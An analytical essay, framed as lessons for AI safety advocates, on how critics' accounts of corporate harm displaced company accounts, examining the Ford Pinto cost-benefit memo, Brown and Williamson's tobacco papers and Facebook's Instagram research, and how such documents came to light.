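# How critics' accounts of industrial harm prevail over company accounts, and what AI safety advocates could use

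## Company accounts of harm and what it takes to displace them

When a product hurts people, the company that made it and its critics usually give rival accounts of what happened. They disagree about the cause, who is to blame and what to do next, sometimes while agreeing on nearly every physical fact. The company normally has the advantage at first, because it knows the product better than any outsider does and because people who see only one injury tend to put it down to bad luck or carelessness. Critics have still won some of these disputes, a few of them against very large firms.

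The same crash can be described as an accident, a driver's fault or a company's choice, and nothing in the wreck itself determines which description to use. On August 10, 1978, a driver stopped her Ford Pinto on a road in Indiana because she had left the gas cap on the roof and it had fallen off. A Chevrolet van hit the car from behind, the car burned, and three teenage girls from the Ulrich family died. The deaths could be called an accident, or blamed on the van driver for not stopping or on the Pinto's driver for stopping there. They could also be blamed on Ford, which had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle with little to protect it. A grand jury took that last view and indicted Ford for reckless homicide, but a trial jury acquitted the company in 1980.

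AI safety advocates, who press for stronger protection against harm from AI, including catastrophic harm, have a practical interest in how disputes between companies and their critics end. People who explain critics' past wins tend to credit the same few resources: internal company records, insiders willing to talk, victims whom the public does not blame, and investigative reporters. It is harder to establish how much each contributed, since critics have also lost despite having good evidence.

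### Three contests

Ford sold the Pinto, a small, cheap car, from 1970 to 1980 and built more than three million. In some rear-end collisions the fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The fight over the car began in April 1974, when the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for a recall. It had largely ended by the time of Ford's acquittal in Indiana. Ford said the Pinto was an ordinary small car, built to the standards of its day and about as safe as its rivals. Critics said Ford knew the tank was dangerous and left it alone to save a few dollars a car.

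In the early 1950s medical researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies spent the next four decades replying that nobody had proved the link and that adults smoked by choice. Their critics came to argue that for most of that time the companies had known that cigarettes kill and that nicotine is addictive, and had worked to keep the public unsure. Company documents strengthened that argument in the 1990s, including some that Merrell Williams, a law-firm paralegal, had secretly copied. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the industry had defrauded the public.

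In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series of articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. The harm that drew the most attention was the effect of Instagram, which Facebook owns, on the mental health of teenage girls. Facebook replied that the reporters had picked out the worst lines from research meant to improve its products, and that many teenagers found Instagram helpful. Critics said that the company's own staff had found the harm and that its executives had put growth first.

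### Frames and causal stories

Communication scholars call an account of this sort a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a particular reading of it. People can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American news, reporters treated a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

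A company account, then, is the frame that a firm or industry offers for a harm linked to its product, and a counterframe is the rival frame that critics offer in answer. For the Pinto they come out roughly like this:

| | Ford's account | The critics' counterframe |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A few severe crashes among millions of cars | A car that burns in crashes people could have survived |
| Cause | The force of the impact, and whoever was driving | A badly placed tank with nothing to shield it |
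| Judgement | Ford followed the law and ordinary practice | Ford knew, and put money ahead of lives |
| Remedy | Sensible standards, with time to meet them | A recall, damages, prosecution |

The rows are connected. Anyone who accepts that the impact caused the deaths has little reason to want a recall, so a critic who argues for a recall before persuading people that something else caused the deaths is probably wasting effort.

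Entman cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that framing matters even when the facts stay the same. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When a second experiment described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. But the disease was imaginary, and participants heard no opponent restate the options, whereas a car owner in 1978 could hear from both Ford and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The experiments show the effect of a frame that nobody contests, and a company would like its own account to remain uncontested.

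Entman cautioned that people read a text through ideas they already hold, so finding a frame in the news does not show that it influenced anyone. He also distinguished between reporters who include scattered opposing facts and reporters who challenge the dominant frame. A journalist can quote a critic far down in a story, feel they have followed the rules of objectivity, and still leave most readers with the company's version.

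Of the four jobs, naming the cause does most to settle blame. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the ways of doing it into four types, and her article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" appeared in Political Science Quarterly (1989). *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of an open textbook on public administration, summarises her types:

- An accidental story puts the harm down to fate or luck, as with a flood.
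- A mechanical story puts it down to things that have no will of their own, or to people who behave like them, such as an official who applies a rule to the letter.
- An inadvertent story puts it down to well-meant action with consequences that nobody intended.
- An intentional story puts it down to someone who knowingly caused it. The textbook's examples are firms that chose profit over pollution control, and cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm.

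The Pinto case can be told as any of the four kinds of story. The accidental story starts with the loose gas cap. The mechanical story starts in Ford's recall office, where reports of burned Pintos arrived from 1973 and reviewers following standard procedure twice found nothing to act on. In the inadvertent story, Ford was in a hurry and locked in a weakness it had not thought through. It brought the car from conception to delivery in 25 months, against an industry average of 43, and began tooling while engineers were still developing the design. The intentional story starts with the crash tests. In 1970 Ford engineers testing modified cars found that the fuel system was vulnerable at fairly low speeds. Tests after the launch gave similar results, and Ford went on selling the Pinto.

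Critics usually try to get a harm classed as intentional, and companies try to get it classed as something else. The label "intentional" is a little misleading, because the textbook's definition requires only that someone knowingly caused the harm, which critics can hope to prove. Hardly anyone claimed that Ford wanted its customers to burn. When a company can no longer call a harm accidental, the natural next step is to call it inadvertent, since the company can then admit the harm, promise a repair and still deny blame.

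### The usual company accounts

Firms under attack draw on a fairly small stock of accounts, and they often use several at once.

One company account is misuse, which attributes the harm to what the customer did. Charles Krik, who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 45 years, sued Exxon Mobil, claiming that asbestos had caused his lung cancer, alone or together with the cigarettes. The jurors found that smoking was the sole cause, according to *Seventh Circuit Franks ‘Every Exposure’ Theory for Extinction* (2017), a post on the lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog. Tobacco companies had disputed for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, but by then it was settled fact and Exxon Mobil could rely on it. This defence is easy to make because the evidence comes from the victim's life, so the firm doesn't have to open its own files.

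A firm can also admit that its product is dangerous but present the accidents as rare. In the Pinto's day, about 4% of fatal car accidents involved fire, and about 15% of those fatal fires came from rear-end collisions. That means about six in every thousand fatal accidents were of the kind that made the Pinto notorious. This figure is useful for setting priorities in road safety, but it doesn't show whether a cheap part would have saved the people in those accidents, which is what the critics wanted to know.

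A third company account is that the science is unsettled, and the cigarette makers are the standard example. In January 1954 most of the big American tobacco companies paid for a full-page advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They told readers that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and promised to help pay for research. The account lasts because researchers often do disagree, especially early on, and because a company that funds more studies looks responsible while it waits.

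Complying with the rules served Ford well. When its engineers designed the Pinto, the only federal standard for fuel systems, from 1967, covered front impacts, so the car broke no federal rear-impact rule. NHTSA proposed a rear-impact test in January 1969 and a harsher one in August 1970, the month the Pinto went into production. Ford chose to meet the milder 1969 version across its cars by 1973. But Ford and other car makers were also filing objections to the harsher test, which weakens this defense. A company gets less credit for obeying a rule it helped weaken, at least from people who learn that it did so.

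Companies also argue that some harm is a fair trade-off for a product people want. Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Small cars as a class had a higher death rate than larger ones, but they let people drive who could not afford anything bigger. This is a respectable argument, and regulators reason the same way. NHTSA had put a dollar value on a lost life in 1972. But the argument sounds much worse when the seller makes it, as Ford found when its 1973 cost-benefit paper became famous as the "Pinto memo".

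Critics tend to answer all of these accounts by claiming that the company knew, could have acted, and chose not to. Proof of knowledge damages the unsettled-science account most, because a firm cannot easily cite public uncertainty about something its own staff had concluded. Evidence that the company passed over an affordable fix works better against the rarity and compliance accounts. The trade-off account suffers when critics can show who made the choice and who bore the risk. The misuse account holds up best, because proving a tobacco company guilty does not show that the smoker wasn't also reckless.

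In *Corporate Homicide* (1981), the sociologists Victoria Swigert and Ronald Farrell traced this change of account through press coverage of the Pinto. They found that before the Indiana indictment, writers had begun to describe Ford in terms usually reserved for ordinary criminals. The coverage had also shifted from a defective product, with costs spread thinly over many consumers, to injuries suffered by particular people, and it portrayed Ford as refusing to recognise the harm. Swigert and Farrell argue that these shifts opened the way to the criminal charge. The order of events fits their argument, but this is only one case, and the press was reacting to lawsuits and regulators as well as influencing them. The grand jury heard about the deaths of three girls and might have indicted Ford regardless of the coverage.

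### Where an account can prevail

Saying that critics "won" the Pinto fight means little without saying where they won. An account can prevail in news coverage, when most reporters adopt its version of the cause, or in public blame, when most people hold the company responsible. It can prevail in official action, when a regulator or prosecutor acts on it, or in a court verdict or a law. It can also prevail in company conduct, when the firm changes the product or how it sells it. Different people decide at each level and apply different tests, so a win at one level need not bring a win at the next. An editor needs a story that will withstand challenge, a regulator needs a defect that fits the statute, and jurors in a criminal trial need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

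The Pinto's critics had mixed results over about two years. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in a suit over a fire that had badly burned Richard Grimshaw, a thirteen-year-old passenger. The judge cut the sum to $3.5 million. In May NHTSA, which had rejected the 1974 petition for lack of evidence, told Ford that the fuel system was defective, and in June Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. Ford disputed the finding of a defect and said that it was acting to end public concern, so the critics had changed the company's conduct but not its account. Ford was later acquitted at the Indiana trial.

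An account also doesn't have to be accurate to prevail. Pintos made up 1.9% of the cars on American roads in 1975 and 1976, and 1.9% of the cars in fatal accidents that involved fire. The Pinto's record on deaths of all kinds was about the same as those of its American rivals, the Chevrolet Vega and the AMC Gremlin. It did somewhat worse than the average subcompact on fires after rear-end collisions. The narrow charge, that Ford left a known weakness at the back of the car, is better supported than the popular belief that the Pinto was uniquely deadly.

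In lawsuits over disease, showing that an industry is to blame may not be enough to win against a particular firm. Gifford (2006), in *The Death of Causation*, points out that in suits over products such as cigarettes and asbestos insulation, a victim often cannot identify the manufacturer whose product made her ill. For example, an insulation worker may have handled several firms' asbestos over thirty years. Jurors can believe everything the critics say about how those firms behaved and still not know which of them caused this worker's disease.

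## What an internal document proves, and what it does not

When jurors believe the worst about a firm's conduct, it is often because a lawyer has shown them the firm's own papers. Outsiders can count burned cars or sick smokers, but they cannot easily find out what a product's makers knew, and the intentional story depends on that. An internal document, meaning a record that a company made for its own use or for limited circulation, can provide that evidence. How much it proves depends on what it shows: that people in the company knew of the danger, that they had a remedy, that they chose against it, or that the company told the public something it did not believe.

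Knowledge is the easiest of these to find on paper. A test report with a date and a list of recipients makes it hard for a company to claim that nobody foresaw the danger. But the report only establishes what those recipients could have known. An engineer can know something for years without the president hearing of it, and a worrying result may be filed with many others that worried nobody.

Every car maker knows that some of its customers will die in its cars, so knowledge of danger alone doesn't separate a reckless firm from an ordinary one. Evidence that the firm also knew of a five-dollar part that would remove the danger comes much closer to doing so. That evidence might be a supplier's price or a test of a modified part.

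Proof of a choice is rarer, because companies more often neglect a proposal than formally reject it. Critics usually infer the choice from the fact that there was a danger and a fix, yet the product stayed the same. This inference is reasonable, but it does not account for the possibility that the people who knew of the danger never discussed the fix with the people who could have paid for it.

To show that a company's public statements differed from its private beliefs, critics need both an internal record and something the company told outsiders at about the same time. Such a gap also gives people a reason to doubt everything else the company says, including the parts that are true.

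Few documents prove all of this, but readers who learn one of these things tend to assume the rest. They have probably assumed more about the Pinto memo than about any other corporate document.

### The sum Ford sent to the regulator

In 1973 two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote a seven-page paper called "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires". Ford sent it to NHTSA to support its objections to a stricter rule on fuel systems. A short table in the paper became famous, and Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* reproduces it in full.

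Ford estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burn injuries and the burning of 2,100 vehicles. It valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700:

180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 = $36m + $12.06m + $1.47m ≈ $49.5 million

On the other side it put a cost of $11 on each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks:

12,500,000 × $11 = $137.5 million (Ford wrote $137 million)

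The cost is almost 2.8 times the benefit, so on these figures the regulator should drop the rule. If V is the value of a life and the other figures stay the same, the rule breaks even when 180V + $12.06m + $1.47m = $137.5m. V is then about $689,000, more than three times the value Ford used.

Ford, however, took its figure from NHTSA, which had put the cost of a death at $200,725 in 1972, and rounded it down to $200,000. The objection that this is too low therefore applies to the regulator's estimate as much as to Ford's. But *Pinto Madness*, the 1977 Mother Jones article by Mark Dowie that made the memo notorious, claims that the car industry had pressed the agency to produce a number.

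Dowie also attacked the other inputs, and here he had a better case than most people who repeat the story realise. Ford had assumed one serious burn injury for every death. Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center put the ratio at ten to one. Ford had assumed an $11 part, but a confidential company cost analysis priced a rubber bladder, which sits inside the tank and holds the fuel if the metal tears, at $5.08 installed. Mother Jones did not rework the sum with these figures. Doing so gives the following:

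| What changes | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Ford's own figures) | $49.5m | $137.5m | Fails |
| A death counts for $689,000 | $137.5m | $137.5m | Breaks even |
| Ten burn injuries for each death | $158.1m | $137.5m | Passes |
| The part costs $5.08 | $49.5m | $63.5m | Fails |
| The part costs $5.08 and a death counts for $278,000, the inflated 1977 value | $63.6m | $63.5m | Just passes |

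The injury ratio alone would reverse Ford's conclusion. These lines need some caution, since McGuire's ten injuries probably included burns less severe than the ones Ford valued at $67,000, and Ford had tested the bladder in rear-end crashes, which the table did not cover. But a critic with access to the paper in 1973 could have argued on Ford's terms, including the price on a life, and had a fair chance of winning the argument.

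### What the memo was about

In the popular reading of the memo, by contrast, Ford discovered that the Pinto's tank was deadly, worked out that paying off the victims' families would cost less than fixing the car, and left the tank alone. Mother Jones said that Ford delayed for eight years because its analysis showed "it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner". A reference entry by Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) still describes Ford as weighing the cost of lawsuits against the cost of correcting the design.

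The table's heading ties the figures to a static rollover test, and the 180 deaths are an estimate for cars that roll over and leak. The Pinto became notorious only for rear-end collisions, which are a different kind of accident. Mother Jones argued that the same small change would have helped in both, and it may have been right about some of the possible changes. But the table doesn't show what Ford thought about rear-end collisions.

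Ford's table estimated costs for the whole American industry, not for the Pinto in particular. Readers could have guessed this from the 12.5 million vehicles it counted, since Ford never made as many as 550,000 Pintos in a year. At $11 each, changing every Pinto built in 1973 would have cost around $5.3 million.

The $200,000 was an estimate of what society loses when someone dies, not what Ford expected to pay a widow. The table has no line for settlements, legal fees or verdicts. Reading the figure as Ford's own liability does more than any other error to make the memo look like a confession, because a firm that weighs its legal bills against its repair bills is trading customers' lives for profit. Ford was comparing social costs with social benefits, as regulators routinely do, though it may have done so selfishly and certainly had an interest in the answer.

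The dates also count against the popular reading. The Pinto went into production in August 1970, about three years before the memo, so Grush and Saunby's calculation can't have led Ford to put the tank where it did. At most, it contributed indirectly to the tank staying there, as part of a campaign to delay a set of rules.

The memo proves that people at Ford estimated that 180 Americans a year were burning to death in rollovers and that an $11 change would save them. The company used that estimate to argue against requiring the change. Many people who understand this correctly find it repugnant. But the memo shows that Ford had some knowledge of the harm, that a remedy existed at a disputed price, and that the company made a choice about public policy. It shows almost no gap between what Ford said privately and what it said publicly, since Ford was telling the regulator what it believed.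 Mother Jones half admitted this when it called Ford "the only company careless enough" to let such a calculation into public records.

### How many people died

Mother Jones claimed that Pinto crashes had caused 500 burn deaths, and perhaps as many as 900, among people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. It attributed the lower figure only to "conservative estimates". When NHTSA investigated, it counted 27 people who died in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire between 1970 and the middle of 1977. The magazine's lower figure is more than eighteen times that. NHTSA did not say how many of the 27 would have lived if the car had not burned, so the number of deaths that fit the magazine's claim may be lower than 27. It could also be higher, if the agency never learned of some crashes.

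A rougher check supports the same conclusion. The UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz gave fire figures in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (Rutgers Law Review, 1991), which the philosopher John Danley reviews in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005). There were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for compacts and subcompacts in general and 6.8 for all vehicles. With a little over two million Pintos in use, that is about 15 such accidents a year, from every kind of crash. Dowie's low estimate, spread over seven years, implies about 70 deaths a year from rear-end crashes alone.

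Schwartz's case rests mainly on comparing the Pinto with other small cars. The Pinto did as well as the Chevrolet Vega and better than the Volkswagen and the Datsun, though worse than the Toyota and the Dodge Colt. Danley asks why nobody wrote a similar exposé of the Volkswagen. The Pinto's rate for deaths of all kinds was 8.7% below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976.

The Pinto's record is worse for fires after rear-end crashes. A Ford analysis for 1975 to 1980 put its death rate in such fires at 2.74, against 2.24 for the other small cars, or about 22% higher. (*Polishing up the Pinto* gives these as rates per million miles, which must be a mistake for per million vehicles.) Schwartz warned against relying on the difference. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine at the back and its fuel tank elsewhere, and this lowered the average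 for the other cars. Later Pintos had an improved fuel system, which lowered the Pinto's own rate. These two effects distort the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has shown which is larger.

Schwartz's comparison does not refute the critics' complaint, because a company can be at fault for leaving out a cheap part even if its car is no worse than average. Rivals that left out the same part would be at fault too.

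### Whether anyone decided

The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann go further in rejecting the popular story. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (1999), they used original documents and interviews to argue that "there never was a 'decision' to market an unsafe vehicle". In their view, the car was a routine product of separate units inside Ford, which dealt with regulators and the rest of the industry. They called the result "sensible bloodshed", meaning harm that comes from the ordinary working of institutions.

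Much of what is known about Ford fits what Deborah Stone calls a mechanical story. The crash-test engineers were mainly trying to help develop a testing standard, not assessing whether the Pinto should go on sale. They were cautious about unproven designs and thought their results inconclusive. The recall reviews found nothing to act on.

Some of Dowie's evidence supports Lee and Ermann's account better than his own. An engineer told him that in 1971 a colleague, Lou Tubben, got permission to give a presentation on safer tanks, and that his boss invited all the company's engineers and the key production planners. Only Tubben and his boss came, so nobody with the power to turn down a safer tank was there to do so. Asked whether anyone had taken the tank problem to Lee Iacocca, an engineer replied "Hell no" and said that person would have lost his job. These are anonymous recollections in a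 hostile article, but they describe a company in which bad news did not reach senior managers. Such a company can avoid ever making the decision that critics want to find.

Lee and Ermann explain persuasively how the harm came about, and their account weakens the charge that a particular person at Ford weighed lives against dollars. It does less to weaken a charge of corporate negligence, which doesn't require such a person. Executives who set a price limit, a weight limit and a 25-month deadline, and who make safety an unwelcome topic, are responsible for the problems their engineers then fail to raise.

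The critics' best reply leaves the memo out altogether. Mother Jones reported that Ford had crash-tested the Pinto more than 40 times and that in every test above 25 miles per hour, without special changes to the structure, the tank ruptured. Eleven of these tests, at an average of 31 miles per hour, came before production began. Only three cars came through with the tank intact, and each had a modification:

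- One had a plastic baffle between the tank and the axle housing, whose four protruding bolts could otherwise pierce the tank. It weighed a pound and cost a dollar.
- One had a piece of steel between the tank and the bumper.
- One had a rubber lining in the tank.

Ford tested the bladder in December 1970 and January 1971, and it worked both times. In the December test the tank ruptured but no fuel leaked. Ford built the Pinto without any of these fixes until the 1977 model, which had the plastic baffle as standard. Dowie added that Ford officials had denied under oath that they had crash-tested the car. If they did, Ford's crash reports prove a gap between what the company knew privately and what it said publicly, which the memo does not.

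In a 1980 article on the Indiana prosecution, available from the Cato Institute, Richard Epstein reports similar charges by Ford's accusers. They said that early tests on modified production cars had shown a weakness at speeds as low as 18 or 20 miles per hour, and that Ford would not change the rear-end assembly because it might cost $10.

Ford had answers to some of this. Its engineers could not put the tank above the axle in the hatchback or the station wagon. Witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether the bladder was practical, and early prototype tests on modified cars don't transfer exactly to the finished car. It is harder to explain why Ford left out the $1 plastic baffle. The Vega also passed rear-end fuel-leak tests that the Pinto failed, so at least one direct rival did better on the point in dispute, whatever the accident statistics show. A critic who relied on the tests and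 the baffle would have had evidence, about the right car and the right kind of crash, that Ford knew of the problem and had a remedy, and strong grounds to infer that it chose not to use it.

### What Brown and Williamson's papers showed

The tobacco papers stand up much better to this kind of checking. Merrell Williams copied thousands of pages from the lawyers' files of Brown and Williamson, the American subsidiary of British American Tobacco. Stanton Glantz and colleagues published a long analysis of them, *The Cigarette Papers*, in 1996.

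In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Six months later the Surgeon General's first report on the subject described smoking as a habit, not an addiction. The first Surgeon General's report to conclude that nicotine is addictive came out in 1988. In April 1994 Thomas Sandefur, the company's chief executive, told a congressional committee under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

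The gap between private and public is about as clear here as it gets, and a reader needs no technical knowledge to see it. But the memo establishes only what a senior lawyer believed, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory result, and it can't establish what Sandefur believed thirty-one years later. Yeaman did have research behind his view. The parent company had paid scientists in Geneva to study how nicotine acts on the body, and he wrote the memo while the companies were deciding whether to give that work to the Surgeon General's committee, which they did not do.

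The same memo is easier to misread on disease. Yeaman lists lung cancer among the "unattractive side effects" of cigarettes, but he introduces the list with the words "we will assume the Surgeon General's Committee to say", so he was preparing for what the government might conclude. Without that clause the list looks like a confession, and leaving it out is much the same mistake as quoting Ford's table without its heading.

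The case on disease doesn't depend on this passage, though. In 1957 British American Tobacco's staff used the code word "zephyr" for lung cancer when they wrote about the evidence against smoking. From the 1960s the company paid a German laboratory for a long series of experiments, named Janus, in which mice developed tumours after researchers painted smoke residue on their skin. In public the tobacco companies kept saying that nobody had proved the link. A 1969 Brown and Williamson proposal explained the strategy with the phrase "Doubt is our product" and recommended doubt as the best way to compete with the facts the public already had in mind.

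The tobacco record is weakest in its evidence of a remedy, at least if a remedy means a better product. In the 1960s British American Tobacco patented a device called Ariel, which was meant to deliver nicotine with far less tar, but never sold it. Nobody knows whether smokers would have bought it or how much safer it would have been. Critics could more easily argue that the companies should have said what they knew, which required no new product.

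The main difference from the Pinto memo is that the tobacco papers corroborate each other, while the popular account of the Pinto rests largely on one table. Without Yeaman's memo or the "doubt" line, the research reports would still show what the company had learned, and the public denials would still contradict them.

### What Facebook's slides showed

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) surveyed and interviewed teenagers about Instagram and presented the results to colleagues on slides. On a 2019 slide, they wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." On a March 2020 slide, they reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The *Wall Street Journal* published both.

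Facebook objected that the question on body image went only to girls who had already said they were having trouble with it. According to Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, the figure of about one in three therefore applied to those girls and not to all girls who used Instagram. The difference can be large. As an invented example, suppose 400 girls in a group of 1,000 have recently felt bad about their bodies. If Instagram makes it worse for a third of the 400, that is 133 girls, or about 13% of the group.

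Raychoudhury also pointed out that some of the research drew on as few as 40 teenagers, and that none of it measured cause and effect. For 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness but not body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse.

Most of this is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude. Teenagers were reporting their own belief about why they felt bad, and there was no comparison group of similar teenagers who stayed off the app. But if self-reports are too weak to show that Instagram hurts girls' body image, they are also too weak to show that it helps with loneliness. The restriction to girls who already struggled doesn't remove the worry either, because these are the girls a careful company would most want to protect. Also, Facebook's own researchers wrote the careless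 headline about "one in three teen girls", presumably because they needed a headline for a slide. When the *Journal* quoted the 32% figure, it kept the condition that the figure applied to girls who felt bad about their bodies.

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a House committee that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with people can have positive effects on mental health. This public statement was selective, given what his researchers had found about body image, but unlike Sandefur's testimony, it was not a flat contradiction. The slides are fair evidence of knowledge, if knowledge can mean a warning sign that a company ought to follow up. They contain almost no evidence on whether Facebook rejected a specific remedy.

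### Whether it matters to audiences

Critics who publish internal documents assume that people will change their minds about a product or a firm when they learn how the firm behaved. The best test of that assumption comes from an advertising campaign called "truth". The American Legacy Foundation, funded by the 1998 tobacco settlement, launched it across the United States in February 2000 for 12- to 17-year-olds. The ads told them how the industry had marketed cigarettes and hidden what it knew, sometimes using the industry's own documents, and did little of the usual lecturing about health. In one ad, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the 1,200 Americans who died from smoking each day.

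Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the "truth" campaign in *Getting to the Truth* (2002) with two national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before the launch and one ten months into the campaign. They compared it with "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign that the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran at the same time and that did not mention the industry's conduct. Teenagers who had seen "truth" ads held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes and beliefs. Those who had seen the Philip Morris ads generally did not, and they were more open to smoking. The study relied on teenagers' own reports of which ads they had seen, which is a weakness because those who already dislike tobacco companies may remember attacks on them better.

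A 2005 study by Farrelly and a different group of colleagues avoided that problem by measuring how much advertising had run in each local television market. The amount varied for reasons that had little to do with any individual teenager, so the researchers could test whether smoking fell faster where more ads had aired. They used annual school surveys of eighth, tenth and twelfth graders from 1997 to 2002. Smoking among these pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to "truth". In 2009 Farrelly's team reported on a survey that had followed the same young people over time. Exposure to the campaign was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke, or roughly 450,000 fewer new smokers by 2004.

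These are good results for an advertising campaign, although the evaluations were not randomised. Cigarette prices were rising after the settlement, and several states were running their own programmes. The researchers adjusted for such differences between markets as well as they could, but smaller and more rural markets got fewer ads and may have differed in ways that no survey recorded. Staff of the foundation that paid for the campaign also co-wrote some of the evaluations.

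A more important limit for a critic with a document is that an evaluation of the whole campaign can't isolate the effect of its message about industry conduct. The campaign was also fast and funny, appealed to teenagers' wish to rebel, and had a budget of roughly $100 million a year at first. The researchers measured attitudes and smoking, not blame, votes or verdicts. The evidence does support the modest claim that telling people a company deceived the public can change their behaviour, if someone pays to repeat the message for years. One newspaper article about a leaked memo gives people far less exposure to the message than that.

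### Why the famous documents are short

The passages people remember are short and simple. Yeaman's line on selling nicotine takes a few seconds to read, Ford's table has two totals, and Facebook's slide had one fraction. Most contain a number, and all set something the reader values, such as a life or a daughter's health, against something the company wanted. A juror can repeat them to another juror without notes. The Pinto crash tests proved more, but their results include speeds, modified prototypes and three partial successes, and hardly anyone outside the case remembers them.

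General Motors had a similar experience. In 1973 Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel-fed fires by the same $200,000, divided the result by 41 million GM cars, and got about $2.40 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to people who had burned in a Chevrolet, and newspapers wrote about GM's paper trail. The courts later cut the damages by more than $3 billion.

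Each of these features leaves something out. A short extract drops the heading, which is where Ford's table mentions rollovers. A single number doesn't show what it is a fraction of, or whose costs it adds up. The moral contrast depends on someone having made a choice, so readers imagine an executive comparing two totals, even where Lee and Ermann found separate departments following their routines. Brevity helps a document spread from a courtroom to a newspaper and then to a textbook, but it also removes the details that would let a reader check it.

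Jurors' hostility to cost-benefit analysis also affects firms that want to behave well. Two weeks before the first big Pinto suit went to the jury, California's Supreme Court set out a product liability test that encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. Danley notes in *Polishing up the Pinto* that Schwartz thought many companies still hesitated to do so, because jurors continue to find such calculations unconscionable. A company that expects this reaction may do the calculation without writing it down, or may not do it at all.

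A misreading hurts critics later, when someone checks it. Dowie's figure of 500 deaths and the mistaken claim that the table counted lawsuits were easy for Ford's defenders to refute, and refuting them made the whole complaint look like a legend. People have misread the correction too. Schwartz called the Pinto case a myth and rejected the picture of the car as a firetrap, but he also thought the California jury had good grounds to hold Ford liable.

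## How insiders and courts bring documents out

Ford put its cost-benefit paper into a regulator's files, where a reporter could find it. Companies rarely disclose such documents themselves. Addison Yeaman's memo about selling an addictive drug stayed private for thirty-one years, while smokers and their families sued the tobacco companies and lost. Records like that usually become public because an employee takes them, a court orders the company to give them to someone suing it, or a legislature demands them. Critics may also need someone who was there, either to explain the records or to describe what nobody wrote down.

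### A paralegal and a box of papers

In 1988 Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a Louisville law firm that represented Brown and Williamson, hired Merrell Williams at $9 an hour to read company files. Cummings and Pollay explain in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that the firm wanted to identify the papers most likely to hurt the company in court. Over about four years Williams smuggled out thousands of pages, some in a slit he had cut in his overcoat lining and some under an old weight-loss corset, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72* (2013). When the firm laid him off in 1992, he took one last stack.

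At first he approached an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor about the papers, but got nowhere. In 1993 he had heart surgery, which he blamed on smoking and on the stress of the job. His lawyer wrote to the firm, offering to return the papers and demanding $2.5 million to settle a health claim. The firm and the company sued him instead. They won a court order that stopped him discussing the papers, even with his own lawyer, and he gave back two boxes.

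He had kept copies. Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had grown rich on asbestos cases, and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew a set to Washington and gave it to Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee that had just questioned the tobacco executives. The *New York Times* ran its first report on the documents in early May 1994.

On 12 May a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The return address was "Mr. Butts", a cigarette character in the comic strip Doonesbury. Glantz (1996), in *Stubbing out the truth*, recalls that he let reporters and officials see the documents if they did not name him. They called him only "a professor", and Brown and Williamson wrongly took this to mean Richard Daynard, a law professor at Northeastern University. The company subpoenaed Daynard, who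 fought the demand for months, which gave Glantz time to work.

Glantz also gave the papers to his university's library. Brown and Williamson found out in January 1995, when a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer told a court that papers in a public library could not be secret. The company sent private investigators to watch the archive, asked for the names of its readers, and then sued the university. The company lost in the San Francisco Superior Court on 25 May 1995 and in the California Supreme Court on 29 June, according to *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*. The library put the papers online in July. Helmore reported in *US tobacco company loses 'addiction' case* that a company lawyer complained that anyone could now steal documents and "launder them through the UCSF library".

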